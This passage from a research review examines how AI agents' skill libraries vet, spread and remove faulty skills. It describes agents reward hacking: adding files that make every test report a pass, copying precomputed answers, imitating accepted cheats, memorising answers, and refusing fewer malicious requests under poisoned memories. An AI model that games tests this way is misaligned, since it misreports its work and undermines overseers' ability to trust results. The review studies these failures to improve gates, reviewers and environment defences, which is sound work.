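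Shang and colleagues made that comparison only on another benchmark, where the agent translates 200 plain-language requests into single shell commands. The agent succeeded on 57.5% with the starter skills, 65.5% with the ungated library and 69.0% with the gated one. The ungated library thus solved 16 more tasks than the starter skills, and the gated library solved seven more than that. They suggest that bad skills do less harm on such short tasks.

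### Which parts of the gate matter

Shang and colleagues removed one check at a time to see what each contributed. The table shows the results on the learning tasks after five rounds.

| Version of the gate | Success | Skills in use |
|---|---:|---:|
| Complete | 72% | 37 |
| No format check | 70% | 37 |
| No semantic review | 68% | 40 |
| No joint selection | 64% | 58 |
| No replay of individual skills | 62% | 45 |

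Removing the replay or the joint selection lowered the score by four or five tasks. The other two differences are only one or two tasks and could easily be due to chance. Shang and colleagues say the checks catch largely different skills, but these scores can't establish that. Establishing it would require a list of the skills each check rejected.

The replay is also a coarse test, because one changed result among its 14 tasks moves the success rate by seven percentage points. A skill that made the agent fail on one task in 20 would affect none of the 14 about half the time. And since ties pass, a skill with no effect would pass more than half the time.

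The agent in the replay is a language model, although Shang and colleagues describe the replay as needing no calls to one, presumably because a program grades it. In the main runs, the agent used 0.77 to 0.94 million tokens per attempt with the gated library. At that rate, one pass through the 14 tasks would take 11 to 13 million tokens for each candidate skill. In the fifth round, the agent used about 0.25 million fewer tokens per attempt with the gated library than with the larger, ungated one, so testing one candidate takes roughly as many tokens as the gated library saves over 50 attempts.

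### How a reward hack could pass

The gate removes skills that lower the score, but a reward hack that works on the held-out tasks raises it. Suppose the agent solves 7 of the 14 held-out tasks, and the gate tests two new skills. With one, the agent tries its program on a small example before submitting. With the other, it adds a file that makes every test report a pass and puts less effort into the task.

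| Skills in context | Passes recorded by a leaky evaluator | Tasks really solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither | 7 | 7 |
| Honest skill | 9 | 9 |
| Hack | 14 | 5 |
| Both | 14 | 6 |

Both skills pass the replay. The joint selection then picks the hack first because it gives the larger improvement. The hack brings the score to 14 out of 14, so the honest skill can't raise it further and stays out of the agent's prompt. The semantic review might flag the hack, but it checks for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe actions, not for attempts to fool a grader.

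The replay therefore needs a strict evaluator, which would record 5 passes for the hack and reject it. It also needs hidden tests with new inputs to catch memorised answers. If the leaky evaluator also graded the final results, a library full of hacks would look like a success. Shang and colleagues used Terminal-Bench's own checker throughout, so we can't tell from their scores whether any of the 37 skills was a hack.

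Even a strict evaluator can admit a skill that combines useful advice with a hack, because the advice raises the true score. Running both the strict and leaky evaluators on the same attempts would help catch such skills. The honest skill in the example adds two passes under either evaluator. A skill with the same advice and the reporting file would add seven under the leaky evaluator and two under the strict one, and that gap is a reason to inspect it. This check would take little extra work, since the agent has already made the attempts.

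### An independent test writer

When a task comes without usable tests, a language model can write them, as in OpenSkill. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvoSkills*, also use separate sessions, here of the same model, to write a skill and its tests. They hide the skill's code from the test writer so that it is less likely to share the skill writer's mistakes. The process works as follows:

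1. The skill writer drafts a skill and runs it on the task.
2. If the output fails any test, the test writer explains the failure and suggests changes. The skill writer revises the skill, and the tests stay the same.
3. Once the output passes every test, the system runs the skill again in a fresh environment and applies the benchmark's hidden tests. The two sessions learn only whether it passed.
4. If it failed, the test writer strengthens its tests and the cycle continues, with at most five hidden checks.

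On 85 SkillsBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 71.1% with the finished skills and 30.6% without skills. When Zhang and colleagues removed the test writer, the pass rate with skills fell to 41.1%. They ran this version only once, but the 30-point drop is far larger than the variation between repeated runs of other methods.

Both versions kept the hidden pass-or-fail check, but the version without the test writer received no explanation of its failures. The drop therefore shows mainly that detailed feedback helps a model repair its skills, not how many bad skills the test writer kept out. The experiment also doesn't show that the test writer's independence matters, because no version had a single session write both the skill and the tests.

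Skill versions that had passed every written test went through an average of 2.4 hidden checks per task, or about 204 in total. The system stopped working on a task after its first perfect result, which it reached on 75 tasks, so about 129 of the 204 versions (63%) failed the hidden tests. A single failed hidden test counts as a failure, and difficult tasks contribute several failures each. Still, a library that relied on the written tests alone would have accepted all 129.

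In one case, the agent had to find a planet's orbital period from measurements of a star's brightness. A skill passed all 15 written tests but only three of the four hidden ones. The written tests allowed an error of 1%, whereas the hidden tests required the period to be correct to five decimal places. Later, the test writer made the opposite mistake and rejected the skill's answer of 3.24156 days because its own, less accurate method had given 3.24158.

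The hidden tests caught the imprecise skill, but they check a skill only on the task the system wrote it for. A skill that stored the correct period and printed it every time would also pass. This may partly explain why CoEvoSkills did so badly on the altered tasks described earlier.

### Counting what a skill fixes and breaks

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLGEN*, test each skill more directly for side effects. SkillGen compares an agent's successful and failed attempts and writes a single skill for that kind of task. The agent then attempts a separate set of tasks with the skill, and SkillGen compares the results with earlier attempts at the same tasks without it. The skill's net gain is

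G = repairs − regressions,

where a repair is a task that the agent passes only with the skill, and a regression is one that it passes only without it. SkillGen revises the skill over several rounds and keeps the version with the highest G. It then admits that version only if G reaches a threshold, which is always at least one task and can rise with the number of tasks. Otherwise, the agent works without a skill.

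Selecting the best version matters because revision often makes a skill worse. By the eighth round, the latest version lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while the best version so far raised it by 8.1. The 8.1-point gain is somewhat inflated because it comes from the same tasks that SkillGen used to pick that version, and the best of eight noisy results is partly due to luck.

The held-out results don't have this problem. Across 80 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy rose in 50, stayed the same in 25 and fell in 5. The largest fall was five points, for Gemma-4-26B on a tool-use benchmark. Ma and colleagues found that some accepted skills gave overly broad advice.

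A skill with a net gain can also break many tasks. One that repairs eight tasks and breaks five has a G of 3, so it would pass a threshold of three. This may be acceptable if later tasks resemble the test set, but not if most of them resemble the five it broke. Reward hacks are an even bigger problem, because SkillGen would count every failure that a hack turned into a pass as a repair.

### Checking revisions but not new skills

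*SKILL-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applies its gate at a different point. Each skill can have a rubric that states when the skill applies and which visible actions it requires or forbids. After each task, the system uses the rubrics of the applicable skills to judge the attempt, then compares that judgement with the actual result. The rubrics may be too lenient if a failed attempt passes them, or too strict if a successful attempt does not.

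A language model then proposes a revised rubric. Skill-V tests it on records of past attempts and accepts it only if it predicts success and failure at least as well as the old rubric on three measures. The revision must also preserve the skill's original purpose.

The agent in these experiments ran on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which trained while the library changed. On ALFWorld's household tasks, it succeeded 95.3% of the time with the revision gate and 75.0% without it. The library accepted 10 revisions with the gate and 46 without it, and only 27 of those 46 would have met all the gate's conditions.

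The model trained alongside the library, so these success rates reflect both changes in the model's weights and the effect of the skills. To isolate the effect of the skills, Ma and colleagues froze the trained model and tested it with different libraries. It succeeded on 78.6% of tasks with no skills, 89.0% with the initial library and 95.3% with the final one. The final library was therefore useful, but this comparison doesn't show how much of its value came from the gate.

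New skills bypass the gate. When an attempt fails, a model writes a skill to fill the gap, and agents can use it immediately, before it has a rubric. A version that added skills but never revised them reached 68.8%, compared with 73.4% for a library that never changed.

Skill-V also treats the environment's verdict as correct, which could lead it to weaken its own defences. Suppose a rubric forbids changing the test files, and an agent passes a task by changing them. Skill-V would count this as the rubric rejecting a successful attempt, and might propose a more permissive one. If the stored records included several such hacks, the new rubric would predict their "success" better and could pass the gate. The requirement to preserve the skill's purpose could still block it, but only if that purpose clearly ruled out the hack.

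### Code review

A reviewer, unlike a gate based on scores, can reject a hack that passes every test. Hu and colleagues tested reviewers on code that agents wrote from the Qwen source's plans. As described earlier, most of those plans told the agents to cheat with a reporting file.

In the simplest version, each agent reviewed its own code before submission. It was prompted to check whether the code would work for any valid input or just exploited the grader, and to rewrite it if necessary. Self-review lowered the hacking rate for every model tested, but most models still submitted some hacks. The agent still had the hacking plan in its context during the review, which may have limited the benefit.

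Separate reviewers worked better and blocked most hacks. Their instructions described a senior engineer deciding whether a teammate's code was a correct and legitimate solution, without mentioning any particular hack. But most of them let more hacks through when they also saw a note that all the tests had passed. With that note, they generally accepted hacks from closed-weight models (those whose developers don't publish the weights) more often than hacks from open-weight ones.

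The note probably had this effect because passing tests is usually good evidence that code works. But passing doesn't show this when the code was written to game the tests. An admission gate should therefore hide the verifier's result from the reviewer.

Hu and colleagues also sent the reviewer's objections back to the planner and coding agent and let them try again after up to four rejections. An agent could have used this feedback to disguise its hack, and the reviewers saw the note about the tests. Even so, every reviewer reduced the share of problems that ended with a hack, and several brought it to zero or nearly zero.

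Even the best reviewers rejected some genuine solutions. This usually matters less for a skill library than for a programmer waiting for a fix, because the agent may write a similar skill later. Even an inaccurate reviewer could stop a hack from spreading. By the earlier formula, a reviewer that accepted 10% of hacks and 70% of honest passes would cut the propagation factor to a seventh, lowering the highest estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 3.40 to 0.49. This assumes that the reviewer's error rates stay the same, but it might accept hacks more often if their comments were more persuasive.

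### Making the environment harder to exploit

Another approach is to remove the loopholes before an agent attempts the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, on multi-step tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs. The tasks had honest solutions, but the original environment also offered shortcuts. One task was to extract certain record numbers from a large log, but OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers in a nearby folder and copied them.

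Thaman tested four protective measures:

- **Reduced file access** removes folders that the agent doesn't need, including the one with the precomputed answers.
- **Randomised outputs** change file names in each run, or add a code that must carry through every intermediate file.
- **Step verification** checks that the agent did the intermediate work.
- **Protected grading** runs the grader outside the agent's environment, blocks changes to its files and rejects badly formed answers.

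| Environment | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---:|
| Original | 6.5% |
| Randomised outputs only | 5.2% |
| Step verification only | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access only | 4.1% |
| Protected grading only | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Together, the four measures cut exploits by 88%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). No single measure came close to that reduction. Their separate reductions add up to more than 100%, so the measures must block some of the same exploits.

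The remaining 0.8% is a minimum, because Thaman detected exploits with fixed rules that might miss new kinds. Thaman also expects the benefit to shrink as models find subtler exploits. All 13 models had higher exploit rates on harder tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no exploits on the standard tasks but exploited 1.8% and 1.2% of the harder ones, although each of these small increases, taken alone, could be chance.

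Thaman's agents did not store skills, so the experiment shows only that a better-protected environment leads to fewer exploits. If agents did store skills, fewer hacks would reach the library's admission gate, and the gate's own replays would be more trustworthy if they ran in the same protected environment. Randomised file names would also expose a skill that relies on a fixed file path to find an answer.

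### How the gates compare

No single test catches every kind of bad skill. The costs in the table are approximate because the studies measured them differently or not at all.

| Gate | Failure caught | Failure missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format check | Missing or badly formed fields | Any fault in the skill's content | Negligible |
| Replay on held-out tasks | Skills that lower the score | Hacks that fool the same grader, and harm too rare to show up | Runs of 14 tasks per skill in Shang and colleagues' design |
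| Semantic review | Invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice | Plausible advice that doesn't work | One model call per skill |
| Joint selection | Skills that conflict with each other | Hacks, which it may prefer to honest skills | Three replays for each combination tested |
| Independent test writer (CoEvoSkills) | Bugs and malformed output | Requirements the writer doesn't foresee, and memorised answers | Repeated tests and revisions, averaging about four cycles per task |
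| Repairs minus regressions (SkillGen) | Skills that break as much as they fix | Hacks counted as repairs, and losses hidden by larger gains | A full set of test tasks for each version |
| Revision gate (Skill-V) | Revisions whose rubrics predict results less well | Faulty new skills, and hacks recorded as successes | Stored records and model calls to propose revisions |
| Self-review | Some hacks | Hacks the agent still considers acceptable | One extra response per attempt |
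| Separate reviewer | Most hacks in Hu and colleagues' tests | Some hacks, especially if the reviewer sees that the tests passed | One model call per submission, and some lost genuine work |
| Protected environment | Known ways to reach the answers or the grader | New exploits, and honest skills that are too narrow | Engineering work and continued maintenance |
| Replay with a strict evaluator and new inputs | Known grader exploits and memorised answers | Exploits that fool both evaluators, and harm on untested kinds of task | The replay, plus building and maintaining a second evaluator |

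## Can a bad skill be removed after others were built on it?

Deleting a bad skill stops agents from opening or calling it, but it doesn't change later skills that copied its code or repeat its advice. To undo the damage, someone has to find those later skills or restore a copy of the library saved before they existed.

### What deletion recovered in one experiment

Shang and colleagues tested deletion on their ungated agent, which kept every skill it wrote. Its success rate had peaked in the third round and then fallen. After the fifth round, they deleted eight skills they had identified as sources of the harm. In another version, they also deleted the skills descended from those eight. They call this version an "oracle" because it needs a record of which skills descended from which, and existing libraries don't keep one.

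| Library | Success on the 50 learning tasks |
|---|---:|
| Round 3, the peak (105 skills) | 62.3% |
| Round 5 (179 skills) | 50.0% |
| Round 5 without the eight source skills (171 skills) | 51.7% |
| Round 5 without the eight skills and their descendants | 56.7% |

Deleting the source skills recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost since the peak, and deleting their descendants recovered another 5.0. Neither deletion recovered the remaining 5.6 points.

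In one case, the agent wrote a skill in round 3 for resolving conflicts in git, which tracks changes to code. In round 4, it wrote two more skills based on that one, for merging and rebasing (two ways of combining separate lines of work). Both stayed in the library after the researchers deleted the original, and the agent failed four of the seven git tasks in the final test set.

The example shows how descendants survive, but not how much harm they did. With only the three starter skills, the agent failed 68% of all test tasks, so failing four out of seven (57%) is not obviously worse. A fair comparison would require running the same seven tasks without the two derived skills.

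### Is the damage irreversible?

Shang and colleagues conclude that "no post-hoc operation can restore the pre-degradation state". Their experiment is too small to establish this. The agent attempted each of the 50 tasks three times, so 1.7 points is two or three runs out of 150, and 5.6 points is eight or nine. Both are far smaller than the 30-point confidence intervals. The peak was also the best of five noisy results, so luck probably raised it a little, and some of the 5.6-point shortfall may be due to chance.

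It is also unclear which skills the oracle deleted. Shang and colleagues count every skill written with an earlier skill in context as a descendant of that earlier skill. By that definition, each of the ungated agent's round 3 skills has 74 descendants, which are all the skills from rounds 4 and 5, and each round 1 skill has 144. The git skill had only two named descendants, which suggests that they used a narrower definition in practice.

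Their formal argument has a gap too. If M is the library, *s* a bad skill, desc(*s*) its descendants and R the success rate, they state that

R(M without *s*) < R(M without *s* and desc(*s*))

whenever at least one descendant inherited the flaw. But deleting a whole lineage also deletes its good skills. Suppose a bad skill costs one point, one flawed descendant costs two points, and five sound descendants add one point each. Deleting only the bad skill gains one point, while deleting the whole lineage loses two (1 + 2 − 5).

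The stronger objection is that, instead of deleting entries, one can restore the library from a snapshot, a saved copy of all its contents at one moment. The model's weights never changed in this experiment, so an agent with the 105 skills from round 3 should again succeed on about 62% of the tasks, allowing for random variation. Skills were only added to the ungated library, never removed or changed, so a date on each one would be enough to reconstruct that snapshot. Shang and colleagues did not test this remedy, but they point out that their gated agent's 72% beats the ungated agent's best round. Their case for checking skills before storage therefore doesn't depend on the damage being irreversible.

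Going back to the snapshot would delete all 74 later skills, including any good ones. The library would also still contain the git skill from round 3, so an agent that continued from there might write the same bad descendants again. To prevent that, someone would have to delete the known sources from the snapshot too, or choose an earlier snapshot.

Reward hacks are harder to notice than the unhelpful skills in this experiment, whose effect showed in the falling success rate. A hack that fools the verifier keeps the recorded success rate high, so nobody would know that the library needed restoring, or to which round. Deleting the original hack may also not be enough, since hacks persisted in several of Hu and colleagues' hard-task chains after the original source had left.

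### Marking a bad skill instead of deleting it

An easier response is to leave the bad entry in place and add a warning. Vaid tested several versions of this in the shared record of submissions, where most agents copied a cheat that the tests had accepted. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna.

| Cheat in the record | What changed | Cheated without the change | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
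| Accepted | A line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Accepted | The sentence explaining how acceptance works was gone | 96% | 81% |
| Accepted | The "accepted" and "rejected" labels were gone | 96% | 88% |
| Accepted | A note said that the visible test was faulty | 95% | 81% |
| Accepted | An honest agent's note explained why it had stopped | 96% | 93% |
| Unlabelled | One warning in the team chat | 64% | 21% |
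| Unlabelled | Two warnings in the team chat | 76% | 3% |

The audit line reduced cheating more than any other change to an accepted cheat, but about two-thirds of agents still cheated. Agents also read in that line that the cheating teammate had been penalised, so fear of a penalty may explain part of the drop. The note about the faulty test had more effect on two other models, reducing cheating by 42 percentage points for gpt-4.1 (to 44%) and by 29 for gpt-5.6-terra (to 32%).

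Chat warnings worked much better when no check had approved the cheat. In a direct comparison, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% after the same warning about one labelled as accepted. Vaid concludes that warnings work before acceptance and largely fail afterwards, but the experiment varied the label, not the timing. The 82% figure is the relevant one for a library with an admission gate, since every skill in it has already passed a check.

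Rejecting a cheat did not make it harmless either. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw these cheats with the reviewer's verdicts, and 59 of the 172 (34%) cheated. The experiment had no comparison group that worked with the cheats removed, so some of the 59 might have cheated anyway.

Vaid leaves open whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop the copying. Deletion would at least prevent new agents from learning the cheat there, but it would do less for agents that had already read it. In the earlier two-problem experiment, such agents cheated more than twice as often as the others on the second problem, even though that problem's record was empty. It would therefore make sense to restart any session that has a deleted skill in context.

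A library can hide a skill from agents but keep it as evidence. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Kumiho that keeps every old version of a memory but leaves withdrawn ones out of normal searches. An investigator can still request them. *FlowEvo* (2026) describes a milder approach, in which the system records evidence that a skill has done harm and gives the skill less weight in later choices. An agent might still receive such a skill when the library has nothing better for the task.

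### Telling agents not to trust their memories

Developers can warn an agent about its memories in general without knowing which entries are bad. In the experiments on misleading feedback, Shao and colleagues told agents that their memories were "for reference only" and that they must decide independently from the current context. The average rate of unsafe choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, compared with zero for agents without any memories.

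The same instruction helped the coding agent that had become less likely to refuse malicious requests. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and it produced harmful code for 13.1% of requests, down from 20.6%. The instruction reversed a little over a quarter of the drop in refusals in this experiment, and a similar share of the rise in unsafe choices in the other.

Vaid's closest equivalent was a header saying that the record described what teammates had done and was for information only. The header lowered gpt-4.1's cheating rate only from 86% to 80%. Such instructions take almost no effort to add, but they apply equally to good and bad entries, so one strong enough to stop agents from following bad advice might also stop them from using good advice.

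### Finding what was built on a skill

Complete removal requires provenance, a record of what each entry came from. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a paper on conversations with language models, defines deletion as removing the chosen content and all later messages derived from it. The same definition would suit a skill library, but two common kinds of record each show only part of what an entry came from.

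A call graph shows which skills call which others. In the sales example, it would lead from `load_sales` to `forecast` but miss `load_stock` and the written note. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) tests a method for recovering dependencies among published skills from their files, using a test set that includes chains up to five levels deep. The method would help find callers but not copied shortcuts, because copying leaves no dependency to recover.

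A record of which skills were in view when an agent wrote a new one would include `load_stock` and probably the note. It would also include many skills unconnected to the fault, especially in a library that puts everything into the context. Skills that call the bad one need attention as soon as someone finds the fault, because they run the faulty code. Skills written with the bad one in view may or may not be affected. One way to check such a skill is to have the model write it again from the same material, without the bad skill or any attempts that used it, and compare the two versions on new inputs.

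The provenance record must also link each skill to the attempts from which a model distilled it. *SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills derived from deliberately poisoned records. These skills triggered the paper's test for policy violations on 10 of 25 tasks before the records were deleted and on 8 of 25 afterwards.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, points out that a system that condenses its records into summaries may destroy the links needed for a later deletion. These links are hard to recover afterward, so the library has to save them when it creates each skill.

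### Withdrawing and rebuilding a lineage

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, propose a procedure for agent memories, including skills, that does have such links. When an entry turns out to be wrong, the system does the following:

1. It follows the links from the bad entry to everything derived from it, directly or indirectly.
2. It withdraws all these entries from use before repairing any of them.
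3. It builds replacements from material that is still valid.
4. It tests each replacement and returns it to use only if every repaired entry it depends on has passed too.

Rebuilding everything may cost more than it is worth, so the system chooses what to rebuild. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if it rebuilds entry *i* and 0 if it doesn't, *w*ᵢ the value of the entry, *c*ᵢ the cost of rebuilding it, and λ the weight given to cost. The system maximises

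Σ (*w*ᵢ − λ*c*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ, with *x*ᵢ ≤ *x*ⱼ whenever *i* depends on *j*.

Under this condition, the system can't rebuild an entry without also rebuilding what that entry needs. Suppose `monthly_total` has a value of 1, `forecast` has a value of 5, each takes 4 units of effort to rebuild, and λ is 0.5. Rebuilding only `monthly_total` gives 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, so the system wouldn't rebuild it alone. But `forecast` adds 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 and needs `monthly_total`, so the system rebuilds both for a total of 2.

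In the experiments, six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries available after a source entry was deleted, corrected or made obsolete. MemoRepair left none, because it withdraws every entry it can trace and the researchers gave it complete records of what each entry was derived from. After deletions, it produced a valid replacement for only 22.4% of the entries it considered repairable on one benchmark and 5.1% on the other. Thorough removal can therefore leave a library without most of what it built on the deleted entry.

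The procedure also depends heavily on complete records. Zhao, Dai and colleagues removed a small share of the links at random and measured how many affected entries stayed in use.

| Links missing | Affected entries still in use | Estimate from 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁹ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 31.9% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 62.3% |

The last column comes from a simple model of the pattern that is not in the paper. If the system can find an entry only when *n* links are all intact, and each is missing with probability *p*, it misses the entry with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The results roughly fit *n* = 19. This is a fitted value, not a count of links, but it shows how a few missing links near the start of a lineage can hide much of what follows.

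### Versions and retests

Repairing a skill creates a new version, which may be worse. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) describes computer-use agents that keep every version of a skill along with its origin. In the image editor GIMP, the agents sometimes revised a skill repeatedly, and the system accepted each revision, but the revisions did not restore success on the task the skill came from. A library should therefore be able to return to any earlier version. Li notes that this requires an explicit record of which version replaced which.

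A repair can also break other skills. Shang, Ge and Guo (2026), in *GraphSkillAA*, describe a system that decides what to retest from a log of the skills used on each task. After it edits a skill, it reruns the tasks that led to the edit, the tasks that used the skill, and any tasks whose logs are missing or invalid. It keeps the edit only if

tasks fixed > tasks broken + original failures still unsolved.

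An edit that fixes five tasks, breaks one and leaves two failures unsolved would pass, since 5 is greater than 1 + 2. The system then tests all the edits that passed together on the full set of tasks. If it rejects an edit, it also reverses any changes tied to that edit, such as a link to a newly added skill.

The model itself reports which skills it used. The program checks that those skills exist and that the report is consistent, but the model could still omit a skill that influenced it. The retests also compare answers with known correct ones. The original verifier for `forecast` has no correct answers to compare against, so it would pass the faulty forecast again.

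The type of test also affects how many outdated entries get through. When Zhao, Dai and colleagues checked only the format of rebuilt entries, 88.6% of outdated ones passed, compared with 29.8% when they checked only performance on tasks. None passed the full set of checks, although it could still miss faults that no check covered.

### Routine maintenance

*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) proposes regular maintenance to keep faults from building up. Each skill has a contract that lists its preconditions, operation, output, validator (a check on the output) and known ways of failing. A graph records which skills can supply inputs to others, which are redundant and which are alternatives. The system uses this information and logs of past tasks to merge duplicates, repair or retire skills, add missing validators, and insert converters between skills whose formats don't match.

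With a library of 200 skills, the SkillOps agent succeeded on 79.5% of household tasks in ALFWorld when the library was maintained and 71.9% when it wasn't. When Song and colleagues gave the maintained library to seven other agents, success rates rose by less, between 0 and 2.9 percentage points. They tested SkillOps only on ALFWorld, and in some settings the agents were given the correct objects and locations for each action.

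SkillOps can also pass a warning from one skill to those that depend on it. It updates a skill's risk score by the rule

new risk = (1 − α) × the skill's own risk + α × the highest risk among the skills it depends on,

where α is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, a skill with a risk of 0.1 that depends on one with a risk of 0.8 would move to 0.45. The idea suits a faulty lineage, but removing it lowered success only from 79.5% to 79.0%. Song and colleagues explain that the agent did not yet use the added validators when it chose skills.

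A successful reward hack might never trigger such a warning. `load_sales` has a validator, returns a table in the right format, has no duplicates and never fails its check, so SkillOps would rate it as healthy. Its risk score would rise only after an independent check, such as a comparison with the sales file, recorded a failure. The warning could then reach `monthly_total` and `forecast`, but not the copied lines in `load_stock`, because the graph records which skills can work together, not which ones an agent had read.
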